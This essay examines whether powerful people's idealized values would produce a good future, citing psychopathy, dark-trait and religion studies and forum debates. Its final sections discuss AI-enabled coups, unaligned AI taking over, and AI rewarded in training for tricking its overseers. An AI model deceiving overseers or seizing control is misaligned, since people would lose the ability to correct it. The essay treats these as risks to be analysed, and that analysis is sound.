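If a controller became callous because the people around him exploited anyone who trusted them, he might regret it once he was safe, or he might decide that his childhood had taught him what people are really like. We can't tell which from the four-year study, because none of its participants had become safe from everyone else or gone through anything like ideal reflection.

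### Beliefs that excuse harm

Information should most affect the beliefs that people use to justify hurting others. Moshagen and colleagues give examples such as the beliefs that you or your group is entitled to more, that the world is a competitive jungle, or that other people are stupid and so deserve to be exploited. An AI could show a controller that the people he cheated weren't stupid, and that most people would cooperate with him if he let them.

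But people high in D don't need any particular one of these beliefs, only some belief that they think justifies what they do. A landlord might overcharge his tenants because he thinks they are lazy. When he learns that they each work two jobs, he decides that they would overcharge him if they could. He holds his opinion of the tenants because it suits what he already wants, even though it looks like a belief about the facts, the P in the expected utility formula.

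With full information, he would lose the excuses that depend on false beliefs, but he might keep others, such as the conviction that he matters more than his tenants. A desire to punish can be hard to classify for the same reason. The 2018 surveys asked people whether they would accept a little suffering to see others get the punishment they deserve. Someone might agree out of spite, or because he believes in just punishment and would still believe in it however much he learned.

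The psychologist Nathan Hudson thinks people justify their bad behavior because nobody wants to see themselves as evil. If he is right, a controller who could no longer justify cruelty would have a reason to give it up. But some people may be able to live with a low opinion of themselves. Scientific American's *The Light Triad vs. Dark Triad of Personality* reports that people with high dark triad scores were less likely than others to believe they were good.

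Narcissists may have particular trouble with reflection. A commenter under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argued that they find it painful, and would surround themselves with ever more extravagant admiration while believing they were growing wiser. This is a stronger objection to trusting a narcissist with power than to trusting his idealized values, since an AI could work out where honest reflection would lead without him having to do it, though he would still have to accept an answer that might be unflattering.

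### When concern for others is missing

A person may also have no false beliefs about the people he hurts but not care about them. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) tested whether this is true of psychopaths. The participants were 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric center, and 35 men from the general population. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, and said whether he would take the harmful action in each.

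All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance, for example by flipping a switch, than with their own hands. The psychopaths' answers didn't differ significantly from anyone else's. In a separate stress test, though, the psychopaths' cortisol, a stress hormone, didn't rise significantly, while the other two groups' did. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong as well as other people do, but that this understanding doesn't motivate them.

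If that is correct, teaching a psychopathic controller moral philosophy wouldn't help much, because he could learn to predict exactly what a kind person would do without wanting to do it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, 2011) compared 24 psychopathic inmates of a Wisconsin prison with 24 other inmates. The study required a score of at least 30 on the standard psychopathy checklist, whereas the Dutch study required 26, and it left out men with intermediate scores. The psychopaths were willing to do 63% of the harmful things described, and the others 51%. For indirect harms and rule-breaking, such as lying on a tax return, the figures were 76% and 59%. For direct physical harms they were 54% and 46%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

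Koenigs and colleagues then divided the psychopaths by how anxious they were. The 12 less anxious men were willing to do 58% of the direct harms, significantly more than the other inmates, while the 12 more anxious men were willing to do 49%. This fits an old theory that some psychopaths lack certain emotions from the start and others become psychopathic because they have too much emotion. But the two kinds of psychopath didn't differ significantly in the planned analysis, and each group had only 12 men.

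The Dutch study could easily have missed a difference of this size. If psychopaths are 8 percentage points more willing to cause direct harm, as the Wisconsin figures suggest, and individuals vary as much as they did there, then the Dutch study, with only 14 psychopaths, had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The men were also asked what they would do, which may differ from what they think is right. A later paper, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do but not what they judged to be right. That supports the Dutch study's conclusion better than its own data do. Cima and colleagues did try to catch liars with a second questionnaire, which asked directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal, but a man who lied about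 the dilemmas could have lied about stealing too.

An earlier experiment by the psychologist James Blair seemed to show that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventions. Those he tested rated a boy wearing a skirt as no more permissible than a child hitting another child. Koenigs and colleagues point out that the psychopaths judged the hitting normally and were unusually severe about the skirt. These were prisoners, and prisoners who wanted to seem reformed might well answer that way.

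Some evidence suggests that psychopaths know roughly what others know about right and wrong. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgment. For tests of moral reasoning, the correlation was about 0.10, which means that if you picked two people at random, the more psychopathic one would do worse about 53% of the time.

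Someone who would push a man off a bridge to save five people might care a great deal about the five, or might just not mind pushing the man. Newer methods can better separate these motives. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of studies that use such methods, finds that people high in psychopathy respond less to moral norms. In several studies they also responded less to the consequences, although other studies didn't find this. So people high in psychopathy who give the utilitarian answer may not be giving it out of concern for the five.

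*Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* combines brain imaging studies and finds that, during tasks involving morality, empathy and other people's minds, psychopaths have less activity than other people in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the right amygdala, and more in some other regions. This makes it less likely that a psychopath is an ordinary person who hasn't heard the right argument. It doesn't show that he couldn't change, since an AI might find a way to give him the missing emotional responses if he wanted them.

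Habryka doubts that anyone is entirely without concern for others. In the comments, he wrote that such psychopaths probably don't exist, because most things in biology lie on a spectrum. After noticing that he had misread the remark he was answering, he added that plenty of people probably have no concern for some other people.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a spectrum isn't reassuring in itself. People's attitudes to others can range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in their pain, so the weight they give to others' well-being can be positive, zero or negative. A controller who gave a stranger's well-being a thousandth of the weight of his own might still make strangers very well off. If he gave it zero weight, he would have no reason to help them, and if he gave it negative weight, he would have a reason to hurt them. Better information would make him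 more effective in all three cases, but it wouldn't change whether the weight was positive, zero or negative.

### Cruelty that people enjoy

Thane Ruthenis doubted that being adored would satisfy a ruler like Putin. He argued that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that terrorizing someone gives a different kind of thrill from being admired by them. He thought some people would prefer to be a tyrant even if they could just as easily be a popular dictator. Another commenter said they knew people like this, several of whom had won scholarships for "leadership potential". These people relished crushing others' wills and bragged about being cold-blooded killers in business and amateur sport.

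Boasting about amateur sport is much milder than wanting a universe of victims. Kaj Sotala described two kinds of people who might want such a universe. The first hates someone, Bob, so much that he keeps making new copies of him to hurt. The second hates nobody, but resembles the people who post flashing images on a forum for epileptics because they find seizures funny. He might torture a trillion Bobs because it is the most cartoonishly evil thing anyone could do.

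Habryka doubted that many people would endorse an obsession like the one with Bob. He also argued that hatred is usually instinctive, which makes it more likely to change once a person is safe and has time to think. That seems reasonable for much cruelty. As another commenter observed, people often hurt others because they feel threatened or fear that someone will leave them unless kept dependent. An all-powerful controller could have much less to fear.

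None of this applies to the man who posts the flashing images. He isn't frightened, and he understands epilepsy, since the joke depends on his knowing what a seizure is. Another commenter thought people with this taste would find beauty and depth in cruelty, would keep inventing new forms of it, and might want to share it with people they love. Most of us hope that future people will make new art as well as preserve the old, and the commenter saw no reason why people who still enjoyed torture after reflection would be less inventive.

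Habryka agreed that this case is much harder for his argument, but he thinks it is very rare, even among authoritarian leaders. He put the probability that Putin has such traits at about 3%. He said that when he looked into reports of leaders like this, he could almost always trace them to propaganda. He also complained that psychopathy researchers seem eager to find people who are completely evil.

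One critic replied by citing prosecutions of people who blackmail children online and write to each other about how much they enjoy it, and added that some torturers in the past also wrote about their enjoyment. Habryka suspected that the real motives would turn out to be something else, but he hadn't looked into these cases. Records in which people describe their own pleasure are hard to dismiss as propaganda, and they are good evidence that some people enjoy cruelty. They don't show how many people do, or how many of those would want to keep enjoying it.

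### Whether people with dark traits want to change

SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* describes a study by Hudson of something close to that last question. He asked more than 460 students which of their traits they wanted to change, gave them tasks to help, and had them answer questions about their personalities every week for four months. Some tasks were meant to make people more agreeable, such as asking a stranger about their life or giving away money they would normally spend on themselves. These tasks reduced all three dark traits, even in students who had said they wanted to become darker.

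Most of the students who scored high on dark traits didn't want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, and most wanted to become more Machiavellian. Yet they also tended to want to be more agreeable, which includes being kind, modest and considerate. Hudson guesses that highly Machiavellian people want to be kind but think manipulating others is a good way to get what they want.

This would be good news about a controller, who would no longer need to manipulate anyone and might still want to be kind. But the students might want to be agreeable for the same reason they want to be manipulative, since people are easier to use when they trust you. A controller doesn't need anyone's trust, so he could stop being kind too. You could test this by asking people whether they would want to be kind if nobody would ever know or reward them for it, though the most Machiavellian people are also the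 most likely to lie.

The students were about 20 years old on average, and Hudson classified them with a 27-question survey, not a clinical examination. They also reported on their own progress, and after weeks of good deeds they may have found it awkward to describe themselves as ruthless. The study shows that dark traits can soften in ordinary young people who do the exercises they are assigned, but an all-powerful sadist wouldn't have to do them.

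How the change came about also matters, because practicing kindness isn't the same as hearing an argument for it. Some students became less dark although they had asked for the opposite. If they were controllers, an AI that followed only their stated wishes would never have given them those tasks. An AI that let them try many ways of living might discover that they were happier afterwards and approved of the change. Whether this second AI would be extrapolating their values or overwriting them depends on whether they would have approved of any other change just as much.

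### Dark traits among people who gain power

Even if very few people would want to hurt others after reflection, such people might be more common among those who become powerful. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that dictators with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. That is a good reason to worry about such people, but a poor way to estimate how common they are, because looking only at the worst catastrophes leaves out dictators who did less harm.

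There are other reasons to expect a connection. Scientific American reports that people with high dark triad scores are more strongly motivated by power, and that extreme malevolence is very rare in the general population. One of Habryka's commenters pointed out that powerful people inevitably hurt somebody, or at least fail to help people they could have helped. This deters people who would feel terrible about it, leaving more positions of power open to those who wouldn't.

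A modest difference in averages can have a large effect on the extremes. Suppose darkness follows a bell curve, and only people more than three standard deviations above the average, about 1 in 740, would still want victims after reflection. If people who reach supreme power are, on average, one standard deviation darker than the general population, about 1 in 44 of them would still want victims.

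This is close to Habryka's 3% for Putin, but the match depends on the inputs. If 1% of the general population would want victims, and power multiplied the odds by the same factor of about 17, the figure for rulers would be roughly 15%. If a taste for cruelty were the only thing that could go wrong, extinction would be better than the gamble on a ruler at 3% only if the bad world were more than 32 times as bad as the good world is good, and at 15% only if it were more than about 6 times as bad.

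Learning more about a particular ruler would help, but nobody can examine him properly. To score inmates on the psychopathy checklist, the Wisconsin researchers interviewed each one for 60 to 90 minutes, read his prison file and rated him on 20 items. A second rater sat in on some interviews to check the scores. People who diagnose Putin rely on speeches, biographies and news reports, many of them written by his enemies or his employees. One commenter inferred from his career in the KGB, the Soviet security service, that he must believe the end justifies the means. He probably does, but so would most people who did well there, and believing it doesn't show that he enjoys using those means.

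Habryka also relies on indirect evidence. He says that almost none of the powerful people whose profiles and biographies he has read fit the description of someone who loves nobody, but a person who loves their own children may still feel nothing for strangers.

A ruler's most revealing acts would be those he had no practical reason to commit. If dictators are cruel mainly to stay in power, they should become gentler as they become more secure. Sotala thinks that several did the opposite, including Stalin and the Kim dynasty of North Korea, who he believes grew more brutal once nobody could check them. He also says that some dictators seem to have committed atrocities just for the sake of it. This is the best evidence in the exchange against Habryka's view, although a ruler who looks secure to historians may have constantly expected a coup.

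## Whether religious and ideological commitments would survive reflection

A person can want others to suffer without enjoying cruelty. He can be gentle, give half his income to the poor and still believe that heretics should burn forever. If he became the controller, much would depend on whether he kept this belief after reflection and, if he lost it, whether he would still want heretics to burn.

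### Commitments that rest on a belief

The optimistic argument is that many commitments rest on claims about the world, such as that God commands something or that one race is superior to the others. If such a claim is false, a fully informed person would know that and stop wanting whatever he wanted only because he believed it.

In the comments under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka guesses that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose, on reflection, to keep a false belief that mattered much for the future, because true beliefs are so useful. He accepts that some people build their whole way of thinking around a doctrine, but he doubts that many of them hold power.

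The argument doesn't cover a value that persists after the belief behind it is gone. A woman might avoid pork because God forbids it and, after thirty years, find eating it disgusting. If she lost her faith, she would lose her original reason but might still feel the disgust. She might not mind if the disgust faded, but people can become attached to rules they first followed out of obedience.

Some people also believe they should not revise their commitments. A party member who has sworn loyalty may see doubt as the first step towards betrayal. A commenter under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* thought that locking in your present values would be very strange and that most people wouldn't do it. But monks and married couples make vows partly because they know their feelings may change.

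A faith can protect itself from evidence in a similar way. When someone learns something new, the odds he gives to God's existence should change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | God exists) / P(evidence | no God)

Suppose a believer is 99% sure that God exists, which is odds of 99 to 1, and his AI shows him evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if there is no God. His odds should fall to 99 to 1,000, so he would be only about 9% sure. But if he thinks God tests the faithful with exactly this sort of evidence, he considers it equally likely whether or not God exists, so he stays 99% sure.

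An AI could get around this by giving its model of him the correct belief. But Yudkowsky's extrapolation starts from a person's own idea of better thinking, and this man's idea of it may be stronger faith. David Althaus and his co-authors point out in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that when fanatics imagine being more the people they wish they were, they may imagine being more devout and zealous. In an earlier note, Althaus suggests that some might regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and use their AI to make the world fit those beliefs instead.

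The essay on fanaticism describes a hypothetical theocrat who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen thousands of executions, and learning the truth would show him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. Althaus and his co-authors ask whether an AI acting in his interests would spare him this knowledge. It might, but it could still work out where honest reflection would lead him, as it could with a narcissist. However, he might have told the AI from the start that he never wanted to become someone who loses his faith.

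An ideology can also be based on an ideal instead of a prediction. One communist supports central planning because he thinks it will make everyone richer, and learning economics could change his mind. Another thinks nobody should privately own a factory, even if common ownership makes everyone poorer, so economic evidence wouldn't change his mind. Althaus expects disagreements about ideals to become more important if AI brings abundance, since there will be less reason to argue about how to create jobs.

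The optimistic argument also assumes an answer to the question of which religion, if any, is true. A devout Christian and a devout Muslim could agree that a controller should learn everything there is to know, and each would expect the result to confirm his own religion. If one of them is right, full information will strengthen his commitment. Some claims about God may also make no difference to anything an AI could observe, in which case a real AI might be unable to settle them.

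It is hard to tell from a survey whether people are confident in their religion or indifferent to the truth. Althaus and his co-authors report that over 90% of people in Pakistan say religion is always right when it conflicts with science, and take this as a sign that many people don't put truth first. But someone who thinks his religion is always right may care about truth as much as any scientist does. Althaus and his co-authors also report that around 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence, which is more worrying.

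### A believer who loses his God

A believer called Samuel might think that the wicked deserve endless punishment and that God will inflict it. If Samuel becomes the controller, reflects with his AI's help and concludes that there is no God or hell, what he wants next will depend on why he approved of hell.

| Why Samuel approved of hell | What he wants after concluding there is no God |
|---|---|
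| God wills it, and he wants whatever God wills | No punishment, since the wish depended on the belief |
| Fear of hell stops people from doing wrong | Some way to prevent wrongdoing, which an AI could find without hurting anyone |
| The wicked deserve it | Someone else to punish them |
| A just world has a hell in it | A hell, and people to put in it |

Habryka's argument works well for the first two rows. In the third, losing his faith could make Samuel more dangerous. Christianity and Islam both reserve this judgment for God, and Althaus and his co-authors think most believers would see it as blasphemy for people to build a hell. While Samuel believes in God, he can leave punishing the wicked to God, but if he stops believing, he will think that no one will punish them unless he does.

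Thane Ruthenis and Habryka argued about a case like this in April 2026. Ruthenis worried that religious zealots might want people to burn in hell, and Habryka answered that it would take a very strong commitment to keep believing in hell while knowing everything. Ruthenis replied that Habryka was assuming the zealot wants people in hell only because God does. The zealot might have come to want this for its own sake, as part of their picture of a just world, and then the wish would "survive God's own dissolution". Ruthenis thought the same could happen without religion. Someone who hates a group might want a world without them, or might feel it was more fitting for them to exist and be in pain.

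Another commenter thought that the zealot might not have to give up much of his theology. Anyone who can reshape the universe is more or less a god, so if the zealot already believes that a god may send people to hell, he could conclude that he may do so himself.

Habryka suggested surveying people on whether they would want to keep false beliefs on reflection, and said his case would be harder to make if they did. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't answer Ruthenis, because someone can want a hell for its own sake without believing anything false.

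It also matters whether Samuel needs wicked people to exist. Ruthenis conceded that you might expect a zealot's ideal world to contain nobody who deserved hell, though he wasn't sure. A commenter joked that people who love helping must want a world full of suffering, so they have someone to help. The commenter's point is fair, because a doctor who wants every sick person treated would still be delighted if nobody fell ill. If Samuel's wish is like the doctor's, his AI can satisfy it from now on by preventing wickedness.

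Samuel might still want to punish people who have already done wrong. If he thinks 1% of those alive today deserve hell, he would send about 80 million people there. That number would at least stay fixed while the rest of the universe grew, as in Habryka's argument about Bob. The exception is the last row of the table, where Samuel might want hell to grow along with everything else.

Reflection could still change what Samuel thinks people deserve. Suppose he believes that a punishment should fit the crime, and that a tyrant has taken fifty years of life from each of a million people. An endless punishment would eventually exceed those 50 million years. Some theologians have answered that a sin against an infinite God deserves an infinite punishment, but Samuel can't use this answer once he has stopped believing in God. So he might still think that the wicked should suffer, but not forever.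 This would be a large improvement, and it would come from his own values, but it depends on his already believing that punishment should be proportionate.

### Hare's fanatic

You might hope to reach Samuel by asking whether he would want the same done to him. The philosopher R. M. Hare turned this question into an argument in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains it with Hare's example of three people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B can simply decide to imprison A. But if B says he ought to, he commits himself to a principle that applies to everyone in the same situation, which implies that C ought to imprison B. B is unlikely to accept that.

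The argument applies even if B owes nothing, because his principle still implies that he should go to prison if he were ever in A's position. Most people can't sincerely want that for themselves.

Hare admitted that a fanatic could escape his argument. By a fanatic he meant someone who cares so much about an ideal that he will sacrifice his own interests to it along with everyone else's. Hare's main example, in the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), is a fascist who accepts that he too should suffer if he turned out to belong to the group he hates. This man is consistent and makes no exception for himself.

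Samuel escapes in the same way, and he wouldn't have to be an unusual believer. Many people who believe in hell think they would deserve it themselves if they died without repenting, and some are terrified of it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare later tried to close the gap by treating an ideal as one more preference, which counts for more the stronger it is and the more people share it. On this view, putting your own ideal ahead of other people's stronger wishes is a kind of egoism. Suppose Samuel's wish to see a sinner burn has a strength of 100 and the sinner's wish not to burn has a strength of 1,000. Samuel then has to give way. But if eleven people shared Samuel's wish just as strongly, their wishes would have a combined strength of 1,100, and burning the sinner would be justified.

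This theory would usually restrain a controller who accepted it, because he is only one person. But he could say that he was right about what sinners deserve, and that counting preferences is no way to find out. Hare also held that anyone can avoid moral constraints by declining to make moral judgments. *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a Moral Apologetics discussion of a book by Hare's son, reports that Hare admitted his theory couldn't accommodate ideals.

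*Ideas Endangering Peace*, a 1966 newspaper report of a lecture Hare gave in New Zealand, reports him as saying that no argument could compel a real fanatic to change, but that real fanatics were too few to worry about. Fanatics "of a sort", such as Nazis and Stalinists, were not at all rare. He thought they could win over whole nations because ordinary people can't separate the ideas that propaganda mixes together, but that intelligent, well-informed people who thought clearly would be in no danger.

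That is encouraging about followers, since extrapolation is supposed to give people this kind of information and clarity. But a leader who believes his own propaganda may be one of the few people Hare thought no argument could persuade.

### What people keep after leaving a religion

Millions of people have stopped being religious, and psychologists have studied how much of their religion they keep. *Religious Residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence from several cultures that religious psychology and behavior persist after people stop identifying with a religion. According to the John Templeton Foundation, formerly religious people fall between believers and people who were never religious in their moral attitudes, personal values and purchases.

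Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in people's values, including the weight they put on tradition, conformity and security. Members of the team report in *Done With Religion?*, a ChurchLeaders article about this research, that the residue seems strongest among former evangelical Protestants and is smaller and less consistent among people who left Catholicism or mainline Protestantism. The longer ago people left, the more their values resemble those of people who never had a religion.

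If the influence of a religion fades after a person stops believing, a controller with centuries to reflect could lose nearly all of it. For example, an influence that halved every ten years would fall to about a thousandth of its original strength after a century. But people who leave a religion often leave its congregation and habits too. A controller could lose his belief and keep both, so the influence might fade more slowly for him.

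The study closest to Samuel's case, *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024), compared belief in hell and the devil among 925 religious, formerly religious and never religious people. The formerly religious were more likely than the never religious to hold these beliefs, and some kept them after they had stopped believing in God. So people can lose the belief that the rest of a religion seems to depend on and still keep some of its other beliefs.

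This gives Ruthenis limited support, because the study was about whether people believe in hell, not whether they want it to exist. Someone who still believes in hell and fears it might be especially eager to abolish it.

Political views seem to follow a different pattern. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples totalling 11,017 people from three countries. Adults who had left religion were more liberal than religious people and, in the pooled data, more liberal than people who had never been religious. Among 1,857 adolescents and young adults followed over time, leaving religion predicted a move towards more liberal views. People who left moved beyond the views they might have held without religion, perhaps because they were reacting against it.

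People with the strongest commitments may never leave their religion, so these studies of people who left could make faith look easier to lose than it is. People can also leave a religion and still believe in God. John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* cites a 2014 survey in which about half of Americans with no religion were still fairly or absolutely certain that God exists. They had kept the factual belief behind their old values.

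Some of the residue may not come from religion. People who volunteer while they are religious often continue after they leave, but Young notes in a research digest for British psychologists that volunteering may simply be part of who they are. People who become religious put more weight on security than even lifelong members do. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *'Residue effect'* quotes one of the researchers wondering whether they learned this from their new religion or chose the religion because of it. If people choose a faith that suits their values, showing them that the faith is false may not change those values much.

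### How many people are fanatics

Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They think the most dangerous fanatics have all three traits, since a Nazi who weighed evidence properly, for example, might still change his mind. They also think fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, counting only deliberate mass killing.

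They estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6% to 12% of humanity, are fanatics. Good data on certainty and hatred are scarce, so they use support for ideological violence as a proxy. For example, they estimate from an older survey of 19 African countries that about 100 million African Christians think violence against civilians in defense of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. But they don't apply the proxy consistently. One of their figures for the United States is the roughly 50 million adults who agree that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over American society, a statement that doesn't mention violence.

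They also ran their own survey, which comes close to testing what Ruthenis suspected. They questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether people agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted only people who agreed with this, separately chose "forever" as the time the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

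Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all these conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers describe the United Kingdom and China as mostly atheist or agnostic, so the figures for those two countries are the most relevant to Samuel, and they suggest that wanting a hell doesn't depend on believing in God.

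Careless answers could explain some of this. Someone clicking at random would agree with the statement about three times in seven, choose "forever" one time in ten if the question about duration had ten options, and nearly always pick at least 1% on a slider from 0 to 100. They would meet all three conditions about 4% of the time, so random clicking can't explain the results by itself. But someone who always chose the most extreme answer would qualify every time. The samples also came from the internet and weren't representative, and the questions may have meant slightly different things in different languages.

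The answers are also first reactions. Someone who wants evil people to suffer forever may be thinking of Hitler and satisfying justice, not of a particular person screaming a million years from now. The survey is much better evidence that some people have this wish before reflecting than that they would still have it afterward.

Habryka objected strongly that the essay describes fanatics as people who defend their ideology at all costs and can't doubt it, but then counts hundreds of millions of people who merely gave a worrying answer in a survey. One defender of the essay agreed that its figure of 200 to 250 million Christian fanatics was too high for such a strict description, and guessed that about a quarter of them might fit it. Habryka thought that was still far too many, and said the essay's numbers were at least a thousand times too high for people who really can't change their minds.

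Another commenter replied that the definition allows for degrees, and that fanatics can make war more likely even if nearly all of them could reform in principle. That is a good defense of the essay's claims about war, which depend on what people do now. It doesn't help much with idealized values, which depend on whether fanatics would reform. Someone's support for violence is a poor guide to whether he would, since he may support it because of a rumor and change his mind as soon as he learns the truth.

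A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the essay focuses mainly on fringe ideologies. The commenter argued that confident liberal and technocratic worldviews can also be dangerous, citing the Indonesian mass killings of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and 1 million people were killed with encouragement from Western powers. A controller with respectable opinions could also be too sure of them to reflect properly.

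Habryka thinks most fanatics soften when their surroundings change, because people are usually fundamentalists only as long as those around them are. He cites no studies of people who have left extremist movements, but some historical evidence supports him. Althaus et al. report that Ku Klux Klan membership fell from several million in the 1920s to a few thousand today. They also mention that 40% of Chinese Communist Party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxism. The Mormons who came to disapprove of polygamy are another example.

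However, falling membership doesn't show what former members believe, and people's surroundings can also strengthen their commitments. Approval of Stalin's historical legacy in Russia rose from 28% in 2012 to 63% in 2023. Some Japanese soldiers refused to surrender for decades after the Second World War. One of Habryka's critics pointed out that an ideology can retain its followers if it keeps control of their surroundings.

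A controller could surround himself with fellow believers and never meet anyone who disagreed with him. An AI could instead work out what he would think after living among all sorts of people, much as CEV imagines everyone growing up together, but someone would have to choose those people. Samuel might give up the doctrine of hell after ten years among atheists and defend it after ten years in a seminary, and asking what he would want on reflection doesn't settle where he should spend those years.

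## What the dispute implies for who controls advanced AI

Samuel's AI could work out what he would believe after ten years among atheists or in a seminary, but only if he asked. If a controller never asks, his idealized values affect nobody, however good or bad they are.

### Whether a real controller would reflect

In a comment on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that if Putin gained all the power, the default outcome would be "much dumber" than the one Putin's idealized values would produce. Putin might not launch probes to settle other star systems. The universe beyond Earth would then contain neither the civilization Habryka expects nor the torture his critics fear.

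Habryka replies that staying the same for centuries would take effort. He doubts that Putin would wake up one day wanting to be dumber than he was the day before, so any step towards greater intelligence would probably be permanent. Even a reluctant ruler with a 10% chance of taking such a step each century would have a 65% chance of taking it within a thousand years and a chance of over 99% within five thousand.

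But a ruler who locks in his present values is also unlikely to reverse that step. Suppose that in each century he has a 10% chance of starting to examine his values seriously and a 20% chance of locking them in instead. The chance that he examines them first is at most one in three, however long he lives.

Another commenter expected Putin to clear the plaque from his brain or take drugs to sharpen his thinking, but didn't expect this to make him compassionate. Habryka answered that he was talking only about whether Putin would make himself much smarter, which leaves open whether Putin would question his aims. The same commenter didn't think Putin was unusual, since plenty of people in Britain or Switzerland also have no interest in questioning their aims. A well-meaning controller might therefore carry out his original plans without reconsidering them.

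Someone who controlled advanced AI would also have fewer people to argue with him. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Rob Wiblin said that even a dictator can't collect all the taxes or hold all the guns himself, so he has to care what other people think. His guest, Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at Forethought, added that hundreds of people help to build a leading AI model, and they might notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person. A leader who replaced such people with obedient AI would no longer need their cooperation and could ignore their objections.

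### A bad human or an unaligned AI

A person can control advanced AI only if it obeys, so progress on making AI obedient can help a would-be dictator. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson considers a president who tries to make a robot army loyal to himself. To go ahead, the president only has to believe that the robots are loyal. If he is wrong, he seizes power and later loses it to an AI with aims of its own. Davidson says that whether you prefer this to the president's permanent rule depends on "various philosophical considerations".

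Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance to an AI takeover, but he thinks extra work on coups is more valuable because so few people are doing it. He argues that hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, whereas many people want more power, and some of them will have a lot of control over AI by default. Because his ranking of problems to work on depends partly on how likely each one is, we can't infer from it which takeover would leave a worse world.

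Habryka expects a better world from almost any human than from a current language model left to itself. But he thinks models that still accept human direction have a decent chance of returning control of the future to people.

Two participants in another forum debate put numbers on the comparison. One guessed that a future run by AIs that had taken over would have 10% to 30% of the value of one under human control. For a future run by aliens, the same person guessed 50% to 90%. The other participant gave these figures:

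| Future | Share of the best value |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI built tomorrow | 100% |
| Aligned AI built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI built tomorrow | 15% |
| Unaligned AI built in 100 years | 25% |

This participant values aligned AI half as much if it is delayed, because they care more about people alive now and their communities, most of which will be gone in a century, than about humanity as a species.

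Neither participant had much confidence in the numbers. The first had spent about a day on the question, and the second hadn't thought much about the exact figures. One used human control as the baseline and the other used aligned AI built tomorrow, so the similarity between 15% and 10–30% doesn't mean much. Neither estimate was for a world under one bad human.

We can still use them to adjust the earlier calculation about Putin. With a 90% chance of a good world, extinction was the better bet only if the bad world was more than nine times as bad as the good one was good. Suppose the good world is worth 80 and the alternative is an unaligned AI worth 20 instead of extinction worth 0. The AI is then the better bet if the bad world is more than six and a half times as bad. This changes Habryka's ranking only if you already thought the gamble was close.

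A takeover is also evidence about the values of whoever carries it out. An AI is less likely to take over if its makers succeeded in giving it the values they intended, so a takeover suggests that they failed. If half of all powerful AIs had good values, and 2% of those and 20% of the others took over, only about 9% of the AIs that took over would have good values.

The same reasoning applies to people, even before we consider whether dark traits are common among those who seize power. If 90% of leaders would create a good world after reflection, and 2% of those leaders and 20% of the rest would seize control of an AI, only 47% of those who seized it would create a good world. Habryka's favourable view of human controllers is mainly about people who end up in charge without doing anything special to cause it, so it should be less favourable for someone who staged a coup.

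The participant who gave the table of figures didn't think a takeover revealed so much about an AI. "Takeover" is a vague word, since you could say that Europe took over the world in the age of imperialism. People also deceive each other, and many would probably say they would do one thing as world dictator and then do another. This participant added that AI learns from human writing, so its values should be closer to ours than an alien's would be. The other replied that an AI might learn from human writing and then be rewarded in training for tricking its overseers. That seems a good reason to distrust the comparison with aliens, but neither participant could answer the empirical question of how much such training would distort an AI's values.

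### How each position changes the case for racing

Suppose Ana's country and a rival are both building powerful AI. The chance that they lose control of it is 10% if both are careful, 30% if only one races, and 50% if both race. If they keep control, each country is equally likely to win, unless only one raced, in which case that country wins 90% of the time. Ana rates a win by her own country at 100 and a loss of control at 0. The table shows how good each situation is for her on average, depending on how she rates the rival leader's ideal world.

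| Ana's rating of the rival's world | Both careful | Only her country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 (nearly the same values) | 89 | 70 | 69 | 50 |
| 80 (like Ben's) | 81 | 69 | 57 | 45 |
| 2 (like Carla's) | 46 | 63 | 8 | 26 |
| −30 (like Dmitri's) | 32 | 61 | −12 | 18 |

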